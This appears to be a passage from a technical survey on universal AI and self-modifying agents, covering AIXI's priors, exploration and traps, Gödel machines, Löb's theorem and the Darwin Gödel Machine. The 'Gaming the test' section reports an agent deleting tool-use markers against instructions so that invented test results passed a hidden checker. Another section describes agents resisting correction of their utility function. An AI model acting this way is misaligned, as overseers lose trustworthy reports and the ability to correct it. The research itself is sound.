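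The example depends on the damage being permanent. Suppose instead that the agent could return to the safe action after one bad round, and that it weights each round γ times as heavily as the one before. Trying the other action would then be worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5γ. This is more than 0.5 if γ is above ⅓, so any reasonably patient agent would try the action once and learn whether it is better.

Refusing may also be correct. If 40% of such actions really are good, agents that try them average 0.4 and agents that refuse get 0.5. Refusing is a mistake only if the prior is wrong, and the agent will never learn from its own experience whether it is.

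### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that a bad prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, can make AIXI keep to almost any behaviour.

1. Take any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing", and any universal mixture ξ.
2. Define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent departs from π, it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 for ever.
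3. Form a new mixture that gives this environment a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number.

Every computable environment still has a positive probability, so the new mixture is as universal as the old one. While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and ξ assign the same probability to everything the agent sees, so conditioning leaves their weights at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

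If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that departing from π leads to hell. Doing so is then worth at most 0.0099, even if ξ predicts a reward of 1 in every round afterwards. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI follows π as long as ξ gives π a value above ε.

Suppose the agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third digit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior averages ⅓, while an agent that guesses at random averages ½. An agent that considers only the next reward avoids the problem, because hell affects only later rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a similar proof for sets of environments that do not contain their own mixture. The proof pairs each environment with a near-copy that punishes departures from π, and gives the near-copy much more weight.

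If the agent has a finite lifetime, a different prior can make it indifferent among all policies. Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which every program begins by scrambling the agent's actions with random bits, one for each step. Averaged over these scramblings, the agent's rewards do not depend on what it does.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

These priors undermine the claim that AIXI is objectively the best possible agent. The claim rested partly on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the top score by definition if the measure and the agent use the same universal machine, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum if they use different ones. With a suitable choice of machine for the measure, a policy of doing nothing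 scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

AIXI was also defended as Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it. This is Wald's admissibility with environments in place of states. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy π is Pareto optimal. If another policy departs from π after some history, there is a computable environment that reproduces the history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as π would and 0 forever to any agent that doesn't. The other policy does worse than π in that environment, so it cannot dominate π.

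Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the true value, but it is not guaranteed to learn the value of other policies.

Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind dogmatic priors unnatural, but they can't find a rule that excludes them. One possible rule would require the chosen machine and some reference machine to simulate each other with short programs. The dogmatic machine for ε = 0.01 can satisfy this rule if π is simple, because it needs only 7 extra bits to simulate the reference machine, and the reference machine needs only a short program to simulate it. The rule would also leave open which machine should be the reference.

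### Good priors and the end of exploration

A sensible prior does not entirely solve the problem. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero on average over time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, report that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property across all computable environments. The proof's key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

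Exploration here means taking an action that does not look best in order to learn what it does, and a single trial may not be enough. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment where "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A second environment is identical until the agent has chosen "down" many times in a row, after which "down" gives 1 forever. An agent that settles on "up" never finds this larger reward in the second environment, but if it keeps testing for it with long runs of "down", it keeps losing reward in the first.

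They use this to prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, which would require the gap itself to shrink to zero in every computable environment. Weak optimality is possible for some ways of discounting, because the agent can keep exploring forever but less and less often. Even weak optimality is impossible with weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) at step k, which make the agent look further ahead over time.

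### Repairing the prior or the procedure

In the worked case, any prior above 0.5 makes the agent try the other action, but its own history gives it no reason to adopt such a prior. The reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as an overlooked record or a report from someone who has already taken the risk. Orseau's theorem also rules out a single prior that works in every computable environment. Bayesian agents do better where they can always recover from mistakes. Leike and Hutter mention a class of environments in which the agent can always return to any situation, and an agent whose horizon keeps growing eventually acts optimally there.

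The alternative is to keep the prior and change how the agent acts on it. One way to do this is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) apply it in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*.

1. Draw one environment at random, using the agent's current probabilities.
2. Follow the policy that would be best if that environment were the true one, for long enough to cover nearly all of the future the agent cares about.
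3. Condition on everything observed, and draw again.

If each round counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, and "nearly all" means 99%, each stretch lasts 459 rounds. These long stretches let the agent carry out a plan whose reward comes late, such as choosing "down" many times in a row.

In the worked case, the agent draws "good" with probability 0.4, and if it does, it tries the untried action. Otherwise it takes the safe action, learns nothing, and draws again with the same probability. The chance that it has not tried the action after ten draws is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The table gives the eventual reward per round.

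| Agent | Untried action is good | Untried action does damage | Average at odds of 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with prior 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bayesian with prior 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Thompson sampling with prior 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The new prior and the new procedure lead to the same results here, but they would not if the probability of "good" were only 0.001. A Bayesian with that prior never tries the action, while the Thompson sampler tries it after about a thousand draws on average.

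### What Thompson sampling guarantees

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the Thompson sampler's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero, provided the true environment belongs to a countable set of environments that each have positive prior probability. The proof relies on the fact that the agent eventually places most of its probability on environments it cannot tell apart from the true one. The best policy for any of these is then nearly the best policy for the true environment.

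The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become less and less likely. A bad prior can also delay learning for a very long time. If the universal mixture is one of the hypotheses, a designer can give it a prior probability of almost 1, and this probability never changes. The agent will then nearly always draw the mixture and behave like AIXI.

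A stronger result is that the Thompson sampler's average regret per round goes to zero under two further conditions. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. First, the weights on future rewards must be positive and decreasing, and the agent's horizon must grow more slowly than its age. Second, the environment must be recoverable, which means that an agent that has behaved as badly as possible can switch to the best policy and lose almost nothing from then on, provided it switches late enough. Recovery is easier if the horizon grows, because the agent then has more time to repair the damage. With the fixed horizon of 459 rounds, recoverability is a very demanding condition.

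Even when mistakes are reversible, exploration can be wasteful. Leike and colleagues imagine a row of levers in which the first is known to give a reward slightly below 1, one of the others gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. With 100 unknown levers and a reward of 0.999 from the first lever, a Bayesian agent stays with the first lever and loses 0.1 in reward over 100 rounds. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

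### Traps

A trap is a low-reward part of the environment that an agent can enter but not leave. The damage in the worked case is a trap and violates recoverability, because no later policy can restore the 0.5 per round that the agent gave up.

Asymptotic optimality does not penalise an agent for entering a trap, because it compares the agent with the best it could still do, and once the agent is in hell every policy earns 0. In the table, the Thompson sampler therefore counts as optimal in both columns. The cautious Bayesian fails in the first, although caution has the higher expected reward under the agent's own probabilities. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case there is treasure inside.

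Later work has strengthened the guarantee without removing this difficulty. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that is strongly asymptotically optimal if the true environment is computable and the agent's horizon is bounded. The paper acknowledges that an agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives zero reward from then on also meets this standard.

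An agent cannot avoid this trade-off by reasoning better about the same evidence, because that evidence does not show whether an untried action leads to a large reward or a trap. An agent that always tests the action will sometimes be ruined, while one whose prior rules out the test will sometimes miss the reward forever. Which is worse depends on how common traps are, and the agent has to judge that from its prior.

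### Testing promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses no prior over environments. For each decision problem in a sequence, the agent chooses an option, estimates the reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that only recommends an option and promises a reward, without describing the world. The set of hypotheses might contain every such rule computable within a certain time.

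A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. The agent must test the hypothesis by following its recommendation, and the total reward from the tests must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

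Suppose the agent can choose between the safe reward of 0.5 and an untried action in every round, and no choice does lasting damage. One hypothesis recommends the untried action and predicts a reward of 1. An agent that expects only 0.5 must test this hypothesis. If the action yields 1, the prediction is correct in every test, so the agent may reject the hypothesis only finitely often. Its estimates must then rise to 1, and since it may not overestimate, it must receive 1 on average. If the action yields 0, each test adds 1 to the total shortfall between predicted and actual reward. The agent may then reject the hypothesis but must keep testing it, more and more rarely.

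Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has a budget. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays the reward it promised and keeps the reward that arrives, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. A small allowance lets them bid again later. In round n, the hypothesis at place i on the list might receive 1/(n × i²). The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time. The order of the list acts partly like a prior, since it affects how soon the agent tests a hypothesis. Unlike a dogmatic prior, though, it cannot prevent a test for ever.

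The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do, and it can handle uncertainty about mathematics. For example, if it can bet on distant binary digits of pi that it has no way to predict, it learns to value each bet at ½.

The theory also assigns no reward to options the agent did not take. This helps with an offer in which one option pays ½ and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. After every sensible choice, the other option seems to have been worth 1, but the agent gets 0 whenever it takes it. The hypothesis that promises ½ for the first option always keeps its word, so the agent learns to choose that option almost always. (Exploration also features in proposals to correct an agent's false beliefs about its own actions.)

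The theory does not protect its agents against traps, because they aim only at the reward for the present decision and ignore the consequences for later ones. In the original worked example, the agent would have to test the untried action, and if the damage occurred, it could satisfy both requirements by estimating 0 forever.

### Putting AIXI inside its environment

AIXI's hypotheses describe only the world outside it. They also exclude any environment that contains another AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers. In such an environment, AIXI therefore lacks what game theorists call a grain of truth, meaning a prior that gives the truth positive probability.

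In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues widened the set of hypotheses using a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, can consider environments that contain agents like itself. Another variant, Self-AIXI (2023), also predicts its own actions but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment.

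In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a more direct change, "joint AIXI", which uses a single universal distribution to predict the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards. Its actions therefore count as evidence about the world, much as they do for an EDT agent. But joint AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, so it isn't guaranteed to predict its actions well.

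Wyeth and Hutter prove that some sequences of actions can prevent joint AIXI from learning its environment properly. In their example, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward, but for some sequences of actions it never becomes reliably confident of this rule. The probabilities in the agent's distribution can sum to less than 1, and rescaling them to sum to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It is unknown whether rescaling also works for environments with chance events. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, so it is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequences itself.

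In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is a "universe" that includes the agent's own policy. Suppose an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier considers two universes equally likely, one where both players cooperate and one where both defect. If it conditions on its own cooperation, only the first universe remains, so it values cooperating at 2. By the same reasoning, it values defecting at 1. An agent that keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the other player gives that player a 50% chance of cooperating either way, so it values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2.

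The framework's new universal predictor covers universes containing agents that use the same predictor, which gives the agents a grain of truth. Their predictions then converge to the truth along the history that actually occurs, and their behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best by its own beliefs. This does not solve the exploration problem, because the cautious agent in the worked case already predicts its own history perfectly and does what is best by its own beliefs.

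The choice of decision procedure also matters for these agents. Two priors can spread their probability over different universes yet produce the same predictions, and so the same best policy. An agent that maximises expected value would act the same way with either prior, but a Thompson sampler might not, because it draws a single universe and acts as if that universe were the true one.

Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent approach to embeddedness, partly because a program can approximate it ever more closely. They think its main limitation is that it assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve its own program.

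## Agents that can change their own policy, 2003 to 2026

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a very strict rule for when a program may rewrite itself. The program may change any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the change will raise its expected utility.

### Rewriting only with a proof

The Gödel machine starts with two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for a proof that running some rewrite of the machine's code now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the resources its actions use and the rewards they bring, its utility function, and whatever the designer assumes about the environment. If it finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace all of the code, including the proof searcher.

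Schmidhuber's Gödel machine compares each rewrite of its code with continuing to search for a better one. Suppose that keeping the present code forever is worth 10 and the machine has found a rewrite worth 12. If it would later find a better rewrite, and waiting for that one is worth 15 after accounting for the delay, the machine cannot prove that rewriting now is better, so it keeps its present code for now. Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine makes is better, in this sense, than continuing to search.

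The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, because the machine could prove anything from inconsistent ones, including that a harmful rewrite is useful. Consistent axioms can still be false. If they imply that an untried lever is safe when it is not, the machine may make a rewrite that is provably good under those axioms but ruins the machine. A proof protects the machine from mistakes in reasoning but not from a bad prior, which enters through the axioms about the environment.

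The machine also has to skip any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. He notes that the machine need not calculate exact utilities, since it may be easy to show that doubling a subroutine's speed saves more time than installing the change takes.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber points out that a proof in favour of a rewrite also covers all the later rewrites it leads to. Such a proof is hard to find if the new program will itself act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

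Suppose an agent takes an action only if a formal system T proves the action safe. The agent considers replacing itself with a faster program that follows the same rule. To approve the replacement, the agent must prove in T that everything the new program does will be safe. It can easily prove that the new program will take an action only if T proves the action safe. It must also prove in T that if T proves one of these actions safe, the action is safe.

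Löb's theorem blocks that step. It applies to any system T that includes basic arithmetic and can check its own proofs. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T already proves φ.

1. Using Gödel's method of self-reference, write a sentence L that T can show to be equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".
2. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because it can check the proof. Putting these together, T proves φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
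3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". It therefore proves "if T proves L, then φ".
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can check this proof too, so it proves "T proves L". With step 3, it proves φ.

The agent cannot prove the general statement that proofs in its own system are reliable. It can therefore trust the new program's proof that an action is safe only if it can already prove the same thing itself, even though it has no particular reason to suspect the new program. It could examine every action the new program might take, one by one, but the faster program was meant to handle situations that the old one had not worked through.

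An agent "tiles" if it approves of successors that reason as it does. The simplest way around the obstacle is to give up exact tiling. Let T₁ be T with the added principle that whatever T proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T. That successor can approve only one that reasons in a weaker theory, so an agent that starts with a hundred such principles, each added to the theory before it, can approve a chain of at most a hundred successors. Whether a UDT agent tiles is part of the later dispute over its prior.

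Other constructions use an endless series of systems, each of which trusts the next. Some of these allow agents to put off a goal forever, a problem known as the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's only goal is that someone presses a button on some day. Today's agent proves that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave a successor that will make sure it gets pressed, and so does nothing. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, instead of requiring proofs, can learn to trust its own later probabilities. Their result concerns beliefs and does not by itself yield an agent that approves its successors.

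### Three ways to value a rewrite

An agent with unlimited computing power can compare the expected values of its rewrites directly, without searching for proofs. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues ask when such an agent would harm itself. In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and names the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that never modifies itself names its current policy each time. In a second version, the agent names its next utility function instead, and its next policy is whichever is best by that function.

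The agent receives utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts future utility by a factor of γ per step. Let π and u be its current policy and utility function, π′ and u′ the ones it chooses for the next step, and h′ the history after the current step. The agent might value an action in one of three ways.

- **Hedonistic:** E[u′(h′) + γV(π, h′)]. The agent scores each step by the utility function it will have by then.
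- **Ignorant:** E[u(h′) + γV(π, h′)]. The agent scores everything by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if π would still choose them.
- **Realistic:** E[u(h′) + γV(π′, h′)]. The agent scores everything by its present utility function, and predicts that the policy it names will choose its next action.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can change its utility function to one that always returns 1. Suppose good play brings 0.6 per step on average, γ is 0.9, and the step in which it types the command still brings 0.6, but afterwards the program would play at random and win nothing.

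| Value function | Keep the utility function | Change it to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent modifies itself, and afterwards may care only about surviving to keep receiving utility. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses to modify itself because it predicts that its future self would act badly by the agent's current standard.

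The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then every action its later policies choose is as good as the one the first policy would have chosen, judged by the original utility function and the agent's beliefs. The agent's beliefs give every possible observation a positive probability. If a successor would do worse than the first policy after some observation, naming it would therefore have a lower expected value than naming the first policy, and an optimal agent would not do so. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as adopting a faster program that acts in the same way, and it may adopt a policy that would act badly in situations that cannot arise.

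The theorem also assumes that an agent's modifications affect its utility function and its beliefs about what it will observe only through what it does in the world. This excludes the lever machine, whose builder reads the agent's program, and Newcomb's problem, whose predictor scans it. A CDT agent turns itself into a one-boxer before the scan because the scan responds to its program, so the theorem does not cover that change.

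Everitt and colleagues list some unwelcome consequences of the realistic agent's stability. The agent will resist its designers if they try to correct its utility function. If it learns its utility function over time, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring. In the earlier case of the safe action and the untried one, the agent's own probabilities favour staying with the safe action, so a Thompson sampler that could choose its next policy by the realistic value function would remove its own exploration. If its prior was wrong, this change would make the error permanent.

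### Which faults grow

The theorem covers only agents that choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model and compares four kinds of imperfection. It measures how much value the agent can lose from step t onwards, compared with what it could still have obtained, with discounting restarted at that step. The loss is at most 1/(1 − γ).

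- **Imperfect choice.** The agent's actions fall short of the best available value by up to ε. The bound on its loss is ε/γᵗ⁻¹, until this reaches the maximum.
- **Wrong utility function.** The agent's utilities are off by up to ε at each step. The bound is 2ε/(1 − γ).
- **Inaccurate beliefs.** The agent's probability for any set of next observations is off by up to ε. The bound is 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).
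- **Wrong discounting.** The agent uses γ when the correct factor is a larger number γ*. If γ is close to 1, the bound is about (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k is the number of steps after which the agent's weight on the future has halved, or −1/log₂γ. (The short formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, without which the loss would not vanish when γ equals γ*.)

Only the first bound contains t. The other three faults can be harmful, but the ability to self-modify does not make them worse. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs still chooses the best successor according to those beliefs, so the successor is no worse when judged by them. An agent that chooses imperfectly, however, can also make a mistake when choosing its successor, and the successor may be worse at choosing than the agent was.

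The formula for imperfect choice comes from discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1, so if the agent tolerates a loss of ε at step 1, δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of policies, each of which names the next. Suppose that a good action brings a reward of 1 at every step and a bad one brings 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent can obtain at most 10. If it tolerates a loss of ε = 0.1, the first 44 policies in the chain take the good action and all the rest take the bad one. Measured from step 1, the bad actions reduce the agent's total by 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, which is within its tolerance. From step 45 onwards, its successor loses the whole 10. An agent with the same tolerance that could not modify itself would lose at most 0.1 from any step onwards.

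The table compares this agent with three perfect choosers, each with a fault just large enough to give the same bound at step 1.

| Fault | Size of the fault | Bound at step 1 | At step 23 | At step 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | 0.1 in total value | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Wrong utility function | 0.005 per step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Inaccurate beliefs | 0.00056 in probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
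| Wrong discounting | 0.8986 instead of 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The second column shows how small an error in belief can do as much harm at the start. Suppose a game pays 1 at the start of every step until the first failure. One action never fails and the other fails with probability 0.2, but the agent believes that each fails with probability 0.1, so it is wrong by 0.1 about both. It may then take the bad action every time and collect 3.6 instead of 10. Unlike the damage from a fault of choice, which can start small and grow until nothing is left, the damage from a fault of belief can be large from the start and stay the same size.

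The bounds describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not say that most such agents would deteriorate. An agent that truly cares less about the distant future also loses very little by its own standard. The result is worrying for designers who care about the long run and use discounting only to make the calculation manageable. They can slow the loss by making the agent more patient. With γ = 0.99, the loss takes about 688 steps to reach its maximum instead of 45.

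"Imperfect choice" here means failing to find the action that is best by the agent's own formula. CDT and UDT use different formulas, and an agent could follow either one perfectly. The result therefore shows that errors in following a formula can compound, but not whether the effects of using a mistaken formula would.

### Rewriting after a test

In practice, nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding a tool to a program that writes code. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that suits one system may hinder another. Their Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of requiring proof that they will help.

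The system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that defines the model's tools and how it approaches a task. The agent can edit this code. At each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A second language model reads the record of the parent's failures and suggests an improvement, and the parent writes the change into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scored badly.

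The system does not always pick the best agent as the parent. An agent with score α and n working offspring gets a weight of

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four offspring gets 0.10, while one that solves 30% and has none gets 0.12. The system is therefore slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent, which is a form of exploration.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in Python software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. The table gives the best scores on the subsets of tasks used during the search.

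| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive did the most harm. Without it, one bad change makes every later change harder. Tětek and colleagues warn of this pattern, although the experiment does not test their theorem. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

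On SWE-bench, the full system scored 11 points higher than the version in which the first agent writes every change. With 200 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A full run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without self-improvement or without the archive. Three full runs on Polyglot gave similar results, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

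Some improvements carried over to other language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the search, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the first agent solved 19%. The best Polyglot agent only slightly outperformed the first agent on other models, solving 33.3% of tasks against 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much of its advantage therefore seems to have been specific to the model it evolved with.

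### What later systems may edit

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the language model, the test, the rule for picking parents, or the step that suggests improvements. It relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at editing itself. This is plausible for coding, but getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at rewriting its own program.

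In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the part of an agent that proposes changes rewrite itself. This part and the part that solves tasks form a single program. On Polyglot, the new system improved about as much as the earlier one. It did significantly better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, unless someone had customised the earlier system for the task. The agents also added features that helped them improve, such as a lasting memory and a record of their performance. When the researchers moved agents from paper review and robot reward design to grading mathematics solutions, the agents were still good at producing better graders. In a further comparison, nearly all of that benefit came from the part that proposes changes.

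The language models and tests stay fixed in these experiments. The rule for picking parents also stays fixed, except in some preliminary trials. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that the improvement accelerates itself or continues without limit.

The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, since an agent's own score may not predict its offspring's performance well. Live-SWE-Agent edits its own tools while working on a task, without a separate period of evolution.

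### Gaming the test

The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced an agent that cheated. The language model sometimes made up a tool's output without using the tool, for example by reporting that tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers gave the system the task of reducing this. Their code recorded special markers whenever the agent used a tool. A hidden checking function, with a perfect score of 2, treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign that the output was made up.

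One agent scored 1.67 by making real improvements. Another scored 2 after only two code changes in its lineage. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the model could keep inventing results without the checker detecting it. Zhang and colleagues report that such cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking functions.

A proof would not necessarily have prevented this. If a designer gave a Gödel machine the checker's score as its utility function, the machine could correctly prove that removing the markers raises its utility. The fault was in the measure, which an agent will optimise whether it relies on tests or proofs. A test can show that a change helps for reasons nobody has put into axioms, such as a tool happening to suit a particular language model, but it covers only the tasks in the sample. A proof covers every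 case the axioms allow, including all later rewrites, but does not establish whether the axioms are true.

An agent that picks its successors by a noisy test also chooses imperfectly, and these errors can compound. The Darwin Gödel Machine has some protection because its agents cannot edit the archive or the rule for picking parents. If a line of descendants gets worse at coding, its scores fall and the system can return to an older agent. The system has no such protection against changes the test does not measure.

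### When rewriting destroys the ability to learn

An agent can rewrite itself in a way that raises its score but leaves it less able to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) works out when this happens for an agent that learns to classify examples. It uses a standard definition, under which a family of prediction rules is learnable if some finite number of examples is enough, whatever their source, to find a rule nearly as good as the best in the family. A family is learnable only if its capacity is finite. Capacity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which the family can give every possible combination of labels.

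Suppose the agent labels points on a line as positive or negative according to the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree d can fit any labels on d + 1 points, so with ten examples, a polynomial of degree 9 fits perfectly even if the labels came from coin tosses. The perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the polynomial will predict the eleventh label. An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit will keep finding successors that look better, but eventually a better fit will no longer be evidence of better predictions.

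Wang and colleagues prove that learning remains possible in the required sense if and only if the combined set of rules the agent could reach by modifying itself has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. A version that contains a single rule has zero capacity, but an agent that can move among infinitely many such versions may be able to fit anything. Changing only how the agent searches a fixed family of rules, such as by switching to a faster optimiser, does not enlarge the set it can reach.

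They propose that an agent should accept a rewrite only if it passes two gates.

1. The error on a separate set of validation examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which the validation error of any permitted rule is likely to differ from its true error, and τ is a chosen margin. The old and new errors may each be off by ε, so the true error falls by at least τ.
2. The new rules must lie within a family that the designer fixed in advance, with a capacity suited to the amount of data.

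The first gate also limits the number of rewrites. If the agent starts with an error of 0.40, the best permitted rule has an error of 0.10, and τ is 0.02, the agent can accept at most 15 rewrites.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often predict well where no such guarantee exists. The proof that an agent will keep expanding past every limit assumes a utility function that directly rewards extra capacity. Without that assumption, an agent with no cap may cross the boundary but need not. The analysis also assumes the examples come independently from a source that never changes, which is rarely true of an agent acting in the world.

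*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the argument to the correction of AI systems. Human feedback is finite data from which a system is supposed to generalise, so a system whose rewrites of itself have given it too much capacity might accept and satisfy every correction it has received, yet learn nothing about new cases. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, resists correction because its present utility function gives it a reason to.

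Both gates work only while they stay in place, and an agent may gain by weakening them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates impossible to edit, having someone outside the agent enforce them, or requiring every change to a gate to preserve the limit on capacity. They do not claim to have solved the resulting regress, in which each safeguard needs another to protect it. If the agent can compute the limit directly, as with a maximum degree for polynomials, it can check a new gate fairly easily. But if the new gate would accept any change that comes with a proof, the agent must trust proofs in its own system before it can approve the gate, so it again faces the obstacle from Löb's theorem.

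## When the estimate of the untaken action is wrong, 2010 to 2021

Löb's theorem can stop an agent from trusting its successors, and it can also lead an agent to absurd conclusions about its own next action. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program and the program of the world it acts in, so it has nothing to learn about the bills, yet some agents of this kind take the $5.

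The wiki entry *5 and 10* describes the mistake informally. The agent knows that it always chooses more money. It supposes that it takes the $5, infers that $5 must be more than $10, and so takes the $5.

### How a proof leads to the smaller bill

Demski and Garrabrant write out programs for the world and the agent. The world's program returns 10 if the agent outputs 10, and 5 if the agent outputs 5. The agent's program spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes 5, and otherwise it takes 10.

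These sentences use the "if" of formal logic. Such a sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so it is always true when its first part is false. When the agent takes 5, "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" and "if the agent takes 10, it gets a million" are both true.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the search can reach. The agent finds it, compares 5 with 0, and takes 5.
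2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take 10, so the second half is true as well.
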